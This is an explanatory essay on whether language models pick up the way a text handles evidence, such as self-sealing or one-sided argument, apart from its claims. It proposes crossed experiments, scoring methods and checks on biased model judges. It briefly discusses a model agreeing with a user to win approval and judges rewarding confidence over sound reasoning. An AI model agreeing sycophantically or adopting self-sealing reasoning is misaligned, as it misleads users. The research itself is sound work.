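# How language models pick up epistemic style from their context, apart from its claims

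## What epistemic style is and how it differs from what a text claims

An epistemic style is a recurring way of gathering, weighing and responding to evidence. For example, a person might set out both sides before deciding, or cite only helpful evidence and have an explanation ready for every objection. Either habit can accompany true or false claims. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often read other people's text before answering a question, and may repeat its claims in their answers. Few researchers have directly tested whether the models also adopt the text's way of handling evidence.

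Suppose two writers both conclude that a new flu vaccine causes chronic fatigue, which it does not. The careful writer describes forty patients who fell ill after the injection. She then reports that a trial of 30,000 people found no extra fatigue among the vaccinated, explains why she thinks six weeks of follow-up was too short, and adds that a year-long trial with the same result would change her mind. The suspicious writer explains away all the contrary evidence, saying that the manufacturer paid for the trial, that a publicly funded university trial with the same result shows how far the manufacturer's influence reaches, and that doctors who see no link fear for their jobs.

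Suppose a language model reads the suspicious article, and a user then asks it whether the vaccine causes fatigue. The model answers, "No. That story comes from people who sell supplements. Someone has coached the patients who say they fell ill, and the fact that more of them come forward every week only shows how well organised the campaign is." The "no" is correct, so a fact-checker who looked only at the conclusion would let the answer pass. But the rest of the answer treats the patients' reports exactly as the suspicious writer treated the trials. If the article's manner of arguing caused this, it is a case of style transfer, which is a change in the epistemic style of a model's output that comes from the epistemic style of what it has read, while the claims stay the same.

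### Flores's account

Epistemic style is a concept from the philosopher Carolina Flores's *Epistemic Styles* (2021). Two people can hold the same beliefs about a topic, see the same evidence and still respond differently, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Flores explains this by differences in their "epistemic parameters", which govern how they deal with evidence. These include whom a person trusts and how much evidence they want before changing their mind. For example, a gritty person and a defeatist may both start out thinking they will probably succeed, but the defeatist drops the belief at the first setback. Another parameter is how a person balances gaining truths against avoiding errors. Some people would accept 101 new true beliefs bundled with 100 false ones, while others would rather have none of them.

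Flores defines an epistemic style as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of values, preferences and goals. A single trait, such as a high threshold for changing one's mind, is not enough to make a style. Gritty people have that high threshold, but they also tend to explain away bad signs and discount anyone who doubts them, which the threshold does not explain.

Her examples include the paranoid style, a label from the historian Richard Hofstadter. It combines a refusal to take evidence at face value with a fear of missing some hidden truth, so people with this style are hard to convince of the official account and quick to consider a secret one. The rationalist style belongs to the online community around the forum LessWrong. Its followers try to revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in), read a lot of statistics,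 look for contrarian explanations and distrust personal testimony. Critics add that they trust their own judgement too much. Black feminist thinkers in the United States, as the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes them, by contrast give more credit to people who have lived through what they describe, and they work out new claims in dialogue. The Cardiff University blog post *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* (2025) adds believers in astrology and tarot, who put first-hand experience above science and need little evidence to form a belief. Calling something an epistemic style doesn't imply that it is a good one.

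*Conspiracy Theories as Culturally Evolved Epistemologies* treats conspiracy thinking as a framework for what counts as evidence, whom to trust and what to do when a prediction fails, rather than as a list of claims. According to a post from LSE (2019), untrained judges given a set of reasoning traits could tell conspiracist writing from scientific critique. This suggests that style can be measured, but conspiracists and scientific critics usually differ in what they claim as well, so the content may have helped the judges.

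An epistemic style is a set of dispositions that a person can have in some settings and lack in others, the way someone may dress flamboyantly at parties and soberly at work. It need not be as consistent as a character trait. Flores offers this account as an alternative to the view that deep character traits, such as open-mindedness or arrogance, explain how people handle evidence. Experiments in social psychology count against that view, since mood, mild social pressure and the framing of a question all change behaviour a good deal. People also drift toward the style of those around them. Many acquire the paranoid style by immersion in conspiracist communities, and rationalists run workshops to teach theirs. According to the Cardiff University post, dropping a style can be hard because it may mean leaving one's friends.

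Language models are a natural place to look for the same drift, because the text a model has just read could influence it as friends influence a person, though the analogy doesn't show how the drift would work. We can study the outward half of Flores's definition, the way a model's output deals with evidence, without deciding whether the model has values and preferences.

### Motivated reasoning, selective evidence and self-sealing argument

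Three habits come up again and again in research on models, and all of them have human originals.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a predetermined conclusion instead of toward accuracy. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between people with an accuracy goal, who use the beliefs and methods they think most appropriate to the problem, and people with a directional goal, who use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. People with a directional goal still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for one without noticing that the search is biased. In a text, this bias shows up as a double standard: "The trial that found harm had only 400 patients, too few to rely on, whereas the trial of 300 that found none was carefully run."

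The goal behind such a sentence can only be inferred. Critics in the 1970s objected that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, not because they wished them to be true. Kunda reports that some theorists came to think experiments could not decide between the two explanations. The objection is stronger for a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to want a conclusion. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political studies, including cues for accuracy and directional goals, and found no strong match with how people had responded. Their main test asked for numerical ratings of opinion, so the results show very little about how the models argued.

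Selective evidence means citing what supports a conclusion and leaving out known evidence against it. "Three clinics saw their patients recover on the new drug" is an example if the writer knows of nine other clinics where patients did not recover. A reader can't detect this habit from the sentence alone and has to know what evidence the writer had. This is easier with a model than with a person, because an experimenter can supply the evidence and check what the model leaves out.

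A self-sealing argument treats counterevidence as further support, so nothing could refute it. An example is "The inspectors found the warehouse empty, which proves that someone warned the owners." *Self-Sealing Arguments* (1999), a University of Idaho teaching handout, lists several ways to build one. An arguer can dismiss every objection with an improvised reason, treat the objection as a sign that the objector is not yet ready to understand, or quietly redefine a key word so that the claim is true whatever happens.

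Resisting evidence can be reasonable. A chemist who gets an absurd reading is sensible to suspect the thermometer, and real conspirators do plant false leads. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, accepts this but faults beliefs that no evidence a person might ordinarily meet could shift. On her account, two people can believe in the same conspiracy, one in a self-sealing way and one not. Someone who thinks drug companies are hiding the powers of acupuncture, but gives up the idea when acupuncture fails to cure their flu, does not hold it in a self-sealing way. That person shares a claim with the self-sealing believer but differs in epistemic style.

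Epistemic style cannot be completely separated from claims, because some styles depend on particular claims. Napolitano explicitly says that believers use the supposed conspiracy to justify dismissing the evidence. The suspicious writer on vaccines likewise needs the claim that the manufacturer buys trials.

### How a language model uses what it reads

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picking one and adding it to the text. Its context is the text it is given before it answers, including instructions, documents, worked examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The numbers set inside the model during training stay the same when it reads a context, so anything it picks up this way depends on the text still being there.

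The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these systems in stages. Pre-training on enormous amounts of material produces a base model, and a base model trained on text simply continues the text it is given. Given half a conspiracy pamphlet, it will probably write a second half like the first. Developers then train the base model further, on chosen examples and with rewards for answers that people prefer, until it follows requests. This makes it an instruction-tuned model, the type behind nearly every chatbot. (Pate and colleagues use "base" in another sense, for a model without an assigned personality.) An instruction-tuned model is no longer meant to continue a pamphlet, so if it still picks up the pamphlet's manner, that is more surprising and matters more.

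Instruction-tuned models also have stylistic habits that don't come from the context. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes one, the habit of denying a modest description to replace it with a grander one, and cites a comparison in which instruction-tuned models differed more from human rhetorical style than base models did. A reply may therefore look slanted even if the context had no effect on it, so judging the context's influence requires knowing how the same model answers without it.

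Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and makes every clue fit, even claiming that the white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A model with one compares how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fit the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. Developers use chains of thought to get more right answers, but the two responses also differ in epistemic style. The sugar-cube response explains away the clue that should have ruled its answer out. Epistemic style can appear in both the chain of thought and the final answer, and the two may differ in style.

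### Four outcomes and four levels

A model replying to the suspicious article can accept or reject the claim about the vaccine, with or without adopting the article's style. Invented replies illustrate each of the four outcomes.

| | Suspicious style adopted | Suspicious style not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim accepted** | "It causes fatigue, and the trials that deny it show who pays for trials." | "It may well cause fatigue, though a large trial found none and a longer one could settle the matter." |
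| **Claim rejected** | "It is safe, and the growing number of complaints shows how well the scare is organised." | "The evidence is against it: vaccinated and unvaccinated people reported fatigue equally often." |

A belief shift is a change in a model's answer or in how far it agrees, whatever the reasoning behind the change. Most research on persuading models measures belief shifts, which can distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns, and style transfer concerns the columns. Style transfer can also be beneficial. For example, a model that reads the careful writer's article might reject her conclusion but still copy her habit of naming what would change her mind.

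There is good evidence that models pick up wording from their context, which is the shallowest level of transfer. Linguistic convergence means becoming more like a conversation partner in word choice, sentence form or length. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models almost always converge on their context more than a random control would, and in many cases more than people do. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found the same excess in eight languages, for both grammatical words and content words. Neither result shows that a model weighs evidence differently, since a reply can copy every "allegedly" from an article and still judge the evidence fairly.

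At a deeper level than wording, epistemic style includes the structure of the argument, meaning whether a reply mentions the counterevidence and how it handles it. Wording and structure can conflict. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which sorts the rhetorical markers in model output by level, gives the example of a passage that admits the questions are complex and then declares one answer clear. A method that only counts hedges would rate that passage as cautious.

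Besides structure, we can look at how a model judges evidence, for instance how much weight it gives to a new vaccine trial. Such judgements can change while the evidence stays the same. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), the same evidence drew different ratings of danger depending on the business goal in the instructions, though that difference came from the goal rather than from a style of argument. Suppose a model gives the new trial less weight after reading the suspicious article but not after reading the careful one. Both articles reach the same conclusion about the vaccine, so that conclusion cannot explain the difference. But the model may simply have believed the accusation that trials were bought, which would be a shift in belief. Experiments that cross styles with claims are meant to separate these two explanations.

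Carry-over, in which a style persists unrequested in a later answer to a different question, avoids much of this problem. For example, the same user might go on to ask why a local bakery closed, and mention that the owner blamed the rent and published the accounts. If the model replies that publishing the accounts only shows how badly the owner wanted to hide the real reason, no claim about vaccines can have led it to that answer. Of the four levels, carry-over would be the most convincing evidence of style transfer, and it is also the level at which a merely local effect should disappear.

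### Three look-alikes

Some replies only resemble style transfer. The simplest case is quotation. A model that summarises the suspicious article will, and should, reproduce the article's self-sealing sentences. A study of style transfer needs to test how the model argues in its own voice, so it has to set aside whatever the reply attributes to its source, or ask about evidence that the source never discussed.

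A model may also adopt a style because a user asks for it, as in a request for a one-sided speech against the vaccine. The speech shows only that the model can argue that way. The one-sidedness becomes interesting only if it persists after the speech, in answers to ordinary questions.

Agreement with the user is harder to rule out. Someone may paste in the suspicious article and add that it finally explains their symptoms. A model trained to win approval may agree and draw its arguments from the article, so that its reply takes on both the article's conclusion and its style. One way to test for this is to keep the article fixed and vary the opinion the user expresses. If the style appears only when the user sides with the article, agreement is the likelier explanation. Another is to look for replies that reject the article's claim in the article's own style, since agreement with a user who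 believes the claim can't explain them.

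## How to measure style separately from claims

Conspiracy pamphlets and medical reviews differ in both their claims and their style, so if a model argues differently after reading one than the other, either difference could be the cause. An experimenter can separate the two by writing texts with combinations that rarely occur naturally, such as a careful argument for a false claim and a conspiratorial argument for a true one.

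### The crossed experiment

For each topic, the experimenter writes four texts. Two argue for a claim, such as that the flu vaccine causes fatigue, and two argue against it. On each side, one text has a careful style and the other a motivated style, which here means applying a harsher standard to contrary evidence and explaining it away. The model reads one text in a fresh conversation and then answers a question that is the same for all four. The experimenter scores how the answer handles evidence, for example by the share of its sentences that are self-sealing, and repeats the procedure over many topics and runs.

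Suppose the average shares came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Text argues for the claim | Text argues against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated style** | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| **Careful style** | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The style effect is the average difference between the styles within each position:

style effect = [(0.30 − 0.12) + (0.26 − 0.10)] / 2 = (0.18 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.17

The position effect is the average difference between the positions within each style:

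position effect = [(0.30 − 0.26) + (0.12 − 0.10)] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.03

A model writes 17 more self-sealing sentences per hundred after reading a motivated text than after reading a careful one, and 3 more after reading a text for the claim than after reading one against it. An experimenter who used only a motivated text for the claim and a careful text against it would have found a difference of 20 per hundred and attributed all of it to style. With a motivated text against the claim and a careful text for it, the difference would have been 14 per hundred.

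Both differences are worth reporting along with their average. Differences of 0.34 and 0 would also average 0.17, but the model would then be picking up the motivated style only from texts that support the claim, which looks more like persuasion than style transfer.

The experimenter also can't tell from the average whether the motivated text raised the share or the careful text lowered it. To find out, the experimenter needs a fifth set of answers, from a model that has read either nothing or a neutral text of the same length. If the share in those answers is 0.11, the motivated text caused nearly all of the difference.

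### Writing texts that differ only in style

Matching the facts means that both writers on one side report the same patients, trials and funding. Both might mention that the manufacturer paid for a trial, but the careful writer can then look for an independent one, while the motivated writer dismisses the trial. This doesn't work for selective evidence, because a text that leaves facts out can't contain everything a careful text does. In that case, the experimenter can only match the number and reliability of the facts each text cites, then test the model on another topic, where the missing facts make no difference.

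Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this kind of matching for wording. They took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had a model rewrite each one in a more confident and a less confident voice, giving it a list of things not to change. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges per thousand words and the less confident ones 13.6. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is perfect, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the less confident ones 0.895. Six models then reviewed the papers and consistently favoured the confident versions. A crossed experiment needs the same checks and probably a stricter one, because a similarity score can miss a change in how an argument treats a trial. Someone has to list the facts in each text and compare the lists.

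Models that rewrite a text also change things nobody asked them to change, such as typos, length and formatting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and found that these side effects can badly distort a comparison between an original and its rewrite. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Applied here, a model would turn a careful text into a motivated one and then turn that back into a careful one, and the experimenter would compare the replies to the two rewrites:

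style effect = score after the motivated rewrite − score after the motivated rewrite made careful again

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the corrected typos cancel out. The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the style. But the direction may well matter. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and boosters before checking consistency, the diffident versions' score rose only to 0.935, still below that of the confident ones.

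Separating style from content automatically would save this labour, but it can go wrong. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a program trained on 20,000 news headlines, using pairs with the same content in different styles and pairs with the same style but different content. The program learned to treat mostly the grammatical structure of the sentence as style.

It is safer to write both texts to the same length from the start than to cut the longer one, because cutting can remove markers of epistemic style. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that truncating answers to a target length also removed hedges and clarifying questions. Cutting the last paragraph of a careful text may likewise remove the sentence about what would change the writer's mind.

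### Why the rejecting replies can't be analysed alone

A reply that rejects a claim in the style of the text that made it is the strongest evidence that a model picked up the style apart from the claim. But comparing styles only among replies that reject the claim biases the result, because the text a model has read also affects whether it rejects the claim. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models agreed more with political claims after reading supporting arguments and disagreed more after reading opposing ones. If careful and motivated texts differ in how well they persuade, the rejections after each will come from different kinds of questions.

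An invented example shows how a style effect can appear from nothing. A model answers 100 questions. On 50 easy ones, 5% of its sentences are self-sealing whatever it has read, and on 50 hard ones 25% are, so style has no effect at all. Careful texts happen to be more persuasive. After motivated texts the model rejects the claim on all the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones, and after careful texts on all the easy questions and only 10 of the hard ones. Among the rejections, the self-sealing shares are:

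after motivated texts: (50 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.25) / 90 = 0.14

after careful texts: (50 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.25) / 60 = 0.08

If motivated texts had been the more persuasive ones, the false effect would have had the opposite sign.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that such conditioning can bias results in any direction and by any amount. It unbalances the groups on everything else that influences the outcome, including things the experimenter didn't measure, such as how hard the questions were. They found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In a medical illustration from *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, treated survivors average 700 on a quality-of-life scale and untreated survivors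 average 750, although the treatment improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive either way.

Coppock (2018), *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, discusses a closer parallel, a study in which researchers emailed American election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with white names. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly. But if an official would answer only the white name, there is no reply to the Latino name to rate. The effect on friendliness is therefore defined only for officials who would answer both. Likewise, the effect of one text rather than another on how a model rejects a claim is defined only where the model would reject the claim after both.

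One remedy is to use claims that the model nearly always rejects. Coppock's minimum check is that everyone responds in both groups. An experimenter can't send an official the same first email twice, but can ask a model the same question a hundred times after each text and count how often it rejects the claim. If it does so at least 98% of the time in every group, dropping the other replies can change each group's average share by at most 0.02 and the difference between two groups by at most 0.04, which is too little to explain an effect of 0.17. However, such claims are unusual. The rigid ones in *Echoes of Agreement* included claims about child abuse, where safety training had fixed the response, and a model that gives a stock refutation may pick up little of anyone's style.

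The other remedy is to ask a later question on another topic and keep every reply. For example, after the vaccine article, the user asks why the bakery closed. Replies about the bakery don't accept or reject the vaccine claims, so none need to be discarded. The question also tests whether the style carries over to a new topic. The effect may be small by then, in which case measuring it will take more runs.

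Some experimenters will still want to know what the model believed beforehand. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that asking people before the experiment avoids the selection problem but may prime them to react differently. Experimenters can avoid this priming with a model by asking it in a separate conversation, which doesn't affect the experimental one.

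Coppock also describes keeping every case by counting an email never sent as an unfriendly one. The equivalent here is the share of all replies that both reject the claim and use a self-sealing argument. This share is a legitimate quantity, but it mixes style transfer with belief shift, because a text that only persuaded less would raise it.

### Scoring words and stance

The simplest style scores count words, and Liu and Ren (2026) show in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* why that isn't enough. Their test has 104 items, ranging from enzyme chemistry to whether freedom matters more than security. They put each item to eight models in five phrasings, asking neutrally for the model's take, for what experts hold, for the model's personal position, for a map of the range of opinion, and for agreement or disagreement with a user who finds the matter clear-cut.

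Their word-level measure is the attribution rate:

attribution rate = first-person phrases / (first-person phrases + third-party phrases)

First-person phrases include "I think" and "in my view", and third-party phrases include "research shows" and "experts argue". A reply with three phrases of one kind and one of the other scores 0.75. Replies with neither kind are excluded.

For the deeper measure, two model judges label each sentence as a report of facts or other people's views, as the speaker's own stance, or as filler. A sentence on which they disagree counts as filler. Then:

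stance content density = stance sentences / (stance sentences + reporting sentences)

Attribution rate, which is a word count, and stance content density can give different results. When the question changed from what experts hold to what the model itself thinks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attribution rate rose by 0.47 but its stance content density rose by only 0.09, so it said "I think" far more often but took a position only slightly more often. With the neutral phrasing, most models had an attribution rate near zero, yet between 27% and 48% of their classified sentences expressed a stance. The two measures are still related, since the models whose attribution rate rose most were nearly always those whose density rose most, though with eight models that is only a rough guide.

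Liu and Ren's phrasings explicitly ask for a report or a position, so their results concern requested style. To study transfer with the same measures, an experimenter would keep the question fixed and vary the text the model reads first. Even then, stance content density would miss the most important difference, because it counts both "The trials are too small to settle this" and "the trials show how far the cover-up reaches" as stance. Self-sealing arguments like the second need their own label, which could come from the CONSPIR checklist of conspiracist reasoning.

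The framework in *Saying More Than They Know* tries to capture the mismatch between how grandly a text speaks and how well it grounds what it says. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "judging by the biopsy results", from performed hesitation, such as calling a question deeply nuanced without saying what is uncertain about it. Its main formula is:

form-meaning divergence = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitation per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

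The study applied this to 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and models. Divergence averaged 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models. The models' texts had 0.114 performed hesitations per sentence, about twice the rate of either human group. 24% of the models' texts left the question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts' texts.

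This matters for any experiment on transfer because it describes what models do by default. A model that reads a careful article and replies that the picture is deeply nuanced may have picked up nothing from it. But the default itself is uncertain. The study prompted the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so some of their hesitation may be a response to that instruction. The study also found no differences between the four models, but it had only 12 to 31 texts from each and could easily have missed some.

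The formula also gives genuine markers very little weight. Experts used far more of them than non-experts (0.283 versus 0.182 per sentence), but adding 1 makes the denominators 1.283 and 1.182, which differ by only about 8%. Divergence is therefore close to the product of ornament and performed hesitation, and grounding a text's claims much better would hardly improve its score. Anyone using the framework to study transfer would do better to report the three densities separately.

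### Tests that don't depend on wording

A model can learn to write "on the other hand" without giving any weight to opposing considerations. Behavioural tests avoid this problem by giving the model evidence and observing how it uses that evidence.

For selective evidence, the experimenter writes, say, ten findings of equal quality on whether a bus lane shortened journeys, five on each side, and asks the model to answer and explain itself using four of them. A simple score is:

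selection score = share of cited findings that support the model's answer − 0.5

Two findings on each side give 0, and four on the model's own side give 0.5. If the score is higher after a motivated article about vaccines than after a careful one, the model has probably picked up a habit, since the vaccine claims have no bearing on buses. *CogBias* (2026) recommends such mixed-evidence tasks because they have a clear standard of correctness. That standard holds only if the findings are equally good, so it helps to have other people rate them first and to swap which side gets which study.

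A prompt used to measure epistemic style must not ask for one side of an issue, because a one-sided answer would then only show that the model did what it was asked. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) includes prompts that ask for evidence either supporting or challenging the user's view, and scores the replies on whether they follow the request. To measure confirmation bias, it uses separate prompts that only mention the user's opinion before asking a question.

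Updating tests measure how much a model's confidence changes after it reads counterevidence, compared with the change Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a claim (odds of 4 to 1), then reads a finding that is four times as likely if the claim is false. Its odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If its confidence falls only to 70%, it has moved 10 of the 30 percentage points it should have.

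Models don't reliably change their confidence too little. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measured the ratio of actual to ideal changes in confidence when a model received advice and couldn't see its own first answer. The ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice, so the model overreacted to opposition. Small changes can also be reasonable. According to *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), two people who start from opposing views and both follow Bayes' theorem can move further apart on the same evidence, at least for a while. A crossed experiment eases the problem because it compares a model with itself. The model sees the same evidence after both articles, and if the topic of that evidence is new, its starting confidence should be about the same too.

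Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, kept prior knowledge out altogether by using made-up words. A model might learn that kitylus normally have some property and that a certain creature is a kitylu, and conclude that the creature has it. Then come new facts, one at a time, some supporting the conclusion and some defeating it. The main measure is:

bias gap = accuracy on supporting updates − accuracy on defeating updates

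They also report an odds ratio, where 1 means no bias:

odds ratio = (supporting right × defeating wrong) / (supporting wrong × defeating right)

On one of the two kinds of reasoning tested, GPT-5.1 had a bias gap of 0.935 and gave up its conclusion on 3.5% of the updates that defeated it. Qwen3-32B had a bias gap of 0.67 when it answered directly and 0.01 when it reasoned first.

Several models said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but did not drop it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening but revised its answer on only 20.3%. A reader who looked for acknowledgement of counterevidence would score those replies as careful. Gemma-4-31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26% when the question about weakening came before the question about the conclusion, so an experiment on style has to keep the order of the questions fixed.

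He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, needed no correct answers at all. If people update properly, nobody can predict from their present opinion which way they will move next, because any foreseeable change should already be part of the opinion. So He and colleagues fit a line through many cases:

change in confidence = M × starting confidence + constant + error

M should be 0, meaning that a model's starting confidence doesn't predict how its confidence changes. If M is 0.1, a model that starts 50 points more confident than another tends to gain 5 points more. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject matter.

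Their instructions come closest to testing style. One told the model to keep its first opinion, and another told it to question that opinion. Average M was 0.082 with the instruction to keep the opinion, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.072 with the instruction to question it, but the margins of error were larger than these differences. The instructions made a clearer difference when only forecasting questions were counted. Since explicit instructions barely shifted the overall average, the style of an article in the context may not shift it detectably, so this measure would need a lot of data or a well-chosen subject.

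*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same principle but found the opposite of entrenchment. Models choosing which experiments to run overreacted to the first results. This may be partly because they received new data, whereas He and colleagues tracked a model's confidence through its own reasoning. But Sadhu and colleagues also supplied new facts, and they found resistance. As a useful extra check, the biochemical study inferred the models' beliefs both from the experiments they chose and from what they wrote, and the two agreed.

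The last kind of test asks whether a model can name, or goes looking for, an observation that would prove it wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a classic puzzle. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers going up by two" learns little from trying 8, 10, 12 when the real rule is any increasing sequence. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. The measure is:

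I:C ratio = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that fit it

In the original 1960 study, people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79, and those whose first was wrong averaged 0.24. The eleven models scored between 0.14 and 0.72 without special instructions. Suggestions developed for humans, such as trying an opposite example, raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average.

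A low ratio isn't always bad, because a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues chose mostly broad rules so that this would seldom matter. A model can also do better without a higher ratio. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often when it reasoned at length (41% of the time against 33%), although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

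The puzzle suits the study of carry-over because number sequences have nothing to do with vaccines. A simpler version works for ordinary questions. After the model explains why the bakery closed, the user asks what evidence would change its answer, then supplies that evidence. If the model names the bakery's accounts and then dismisses them, it has shown a self-sealing habit, regardless of its wording.

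None of these studies varied the style of a text that the model had read. They describe how models behave by default, and their measures still need to be used in a crossed experiment. They also measure only behaviour; probing a model's internal activity is another option.

### Who does the scoring

Counting self-sealing sentences in thousands of replies by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have another model do it. These model judges have strong preferences. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people comparing pairs of stories chose the one by a reasoning model 55.2% of the time, while a model judge chose it in 59 of 60 pairs. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several known biases of model judges, including a preference for phrases like "studies show" and a tendency to check whether the conclusion is right while overlooking fallacies in the reasoning.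 That last bias would ruin this measurement, because the replies of most interest reach a correct conclusion by bad reasoning.

It helps to ask a model judge narrow questions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that model judges who disagreed about which answer was better still agreed on 85.9% of judgements about particular attributes, close to the 91.9% among judges who preferred the same answer. So "Does this sentence treat the absence of evidence as evidence?" is a better question than "Is this well reasoned?", because a judge answering the second may also reward confidence, as the reviewers in *Style over Substance?* did. Letting the judge reason before it answers also seems to help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this reduced every bias tested, including the bias toward long answers.

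But agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) traced 2,030 errors to models that treated a factual statement as neutral when its author was using it to argue. "The manufacturer paid for the trial" is such a statement. Only human labels can show how often a judge makes this mistake, and they are scarce. Liu and Ren had none, and didn't record how often their two judges disagreed. *Saying More Than They Know* didn't formally check its labels against human readers. He and colleagues compared their judge with two people and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but on no more than 20 problems each. They were also measuring confidence, which is easier to recognize in a text than a self-sealing argument.

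Longer replies can produce a false effect even with a perfect judge, because they give any pattern more chances to appear, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes. If 5% of sentences are self-sealing, a reply of 10 sentences has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a reply of 30 sentences has a 79% chance. Scoring the share of sentences that are self-sealing avoids this. Sentences from the same conversation are also not independent observations, and the paper advises researchers to treat the conversation or the task as the unit when they estimate uncertainty.

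A difference in topic can also be mistaken for a difference in style. Replies about drug companies may contain more accusations than replies about bakeries, whatever the model read first. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recognise style, controls the topic where it can so that a program can't succeed by recognising the topic instead. A crossed experiment controls the topic by using the same topics in all four groups, and it needs enough topics that one unusual topic can't determine the result.

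The hardest error to catch occurs when a judge mistakes disagreement for bad reasoning. For example, a judge who trusts a small trial may mark a reply's fair objection to its size as an excuse. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) addresses a related confusion by scoring how far a reply rejects the other person's claim separately from its other qualities. Judges are told not to count doubts the replier expresses about their own view, or negations quoted from someone else, as rejection. Because earlier mistakes had been false positives, the guide also tells judges not to count unclear cases.

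The crossed experiment removes part of this error. If a judge adds the same amount to every reply that follows a text against the vaccine, that amount cancels when the experimenter compares styles within that position. The error doesn't cancel if the style of the text also changes what the model concludes. Suppose a judge adds 0.20 to the score of any reply whose conclusion it disagrees with, and this happens in 40% of replies after motivated texts and 20% after careful ones. The judge's bias then adds 0.04 to the style effect, nearly a quarter of the 0.17 in the invented results.

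A direct way to check a judge for prejudice is to write pairs of replies that reason identically but reach opposite conclusions, with the facts reversed to match, and compare their scores. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used a quicker check, giving judges one-word positions such as "agree" or "disagree" with no argument. The judges gave these very low scores, since there was little to assess. But a judge that scores two single words alike may still score an argument lower because of its conclusion, so the matched pairs are the better test.

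## How a model infers a kind of writer and copies the wording

A base model learns by predicting the next word of books, articles and forum threads, most of which have one writer with consistent habits. For example, a writer who has explained away three objections will probably explain away the fourth. A model that detects such habits predicts the rest of the document better, so training should teach it to continue a text in the same style.

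### The hidden writer

The writer influences all of the text but never appears in it, so statisticians would call the writer a latent variable. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues used a latent variable to explain how models pick up a task from examples. After reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish", without being told to name nationalities. They propose that the model infers what sort of document would contain such sentences and then predicts how that sort of document continues.

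Their formula adapts easily to writers. Let z be the kind of writer:

p(next text | context) = Σ over z of p(next text | z, context) × p(z | context)

The probability of the next text is an average of the probabilities that each kind of writer would produce it, weighted by how probable that kind of writer is given the context. For style transfer, the kind of writer, z, has two parts, manner (the writer's epistemic style) and position (what the writer claims).

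Here is an invented example for manner alone. One writer in ten is one-sided, so the odds before reading anything are 1 to 9. Each sentence of an article is 1.5 times as likely to come from a one-sided writer as from a balanced one, so by Bayes' theorem each sentence multiplies the odds by 1.5. After six sentences:

odds = (1/9) × 1.5⁶ = 1.27

probability = 1.27 / (1 + 1.27) = 0.56

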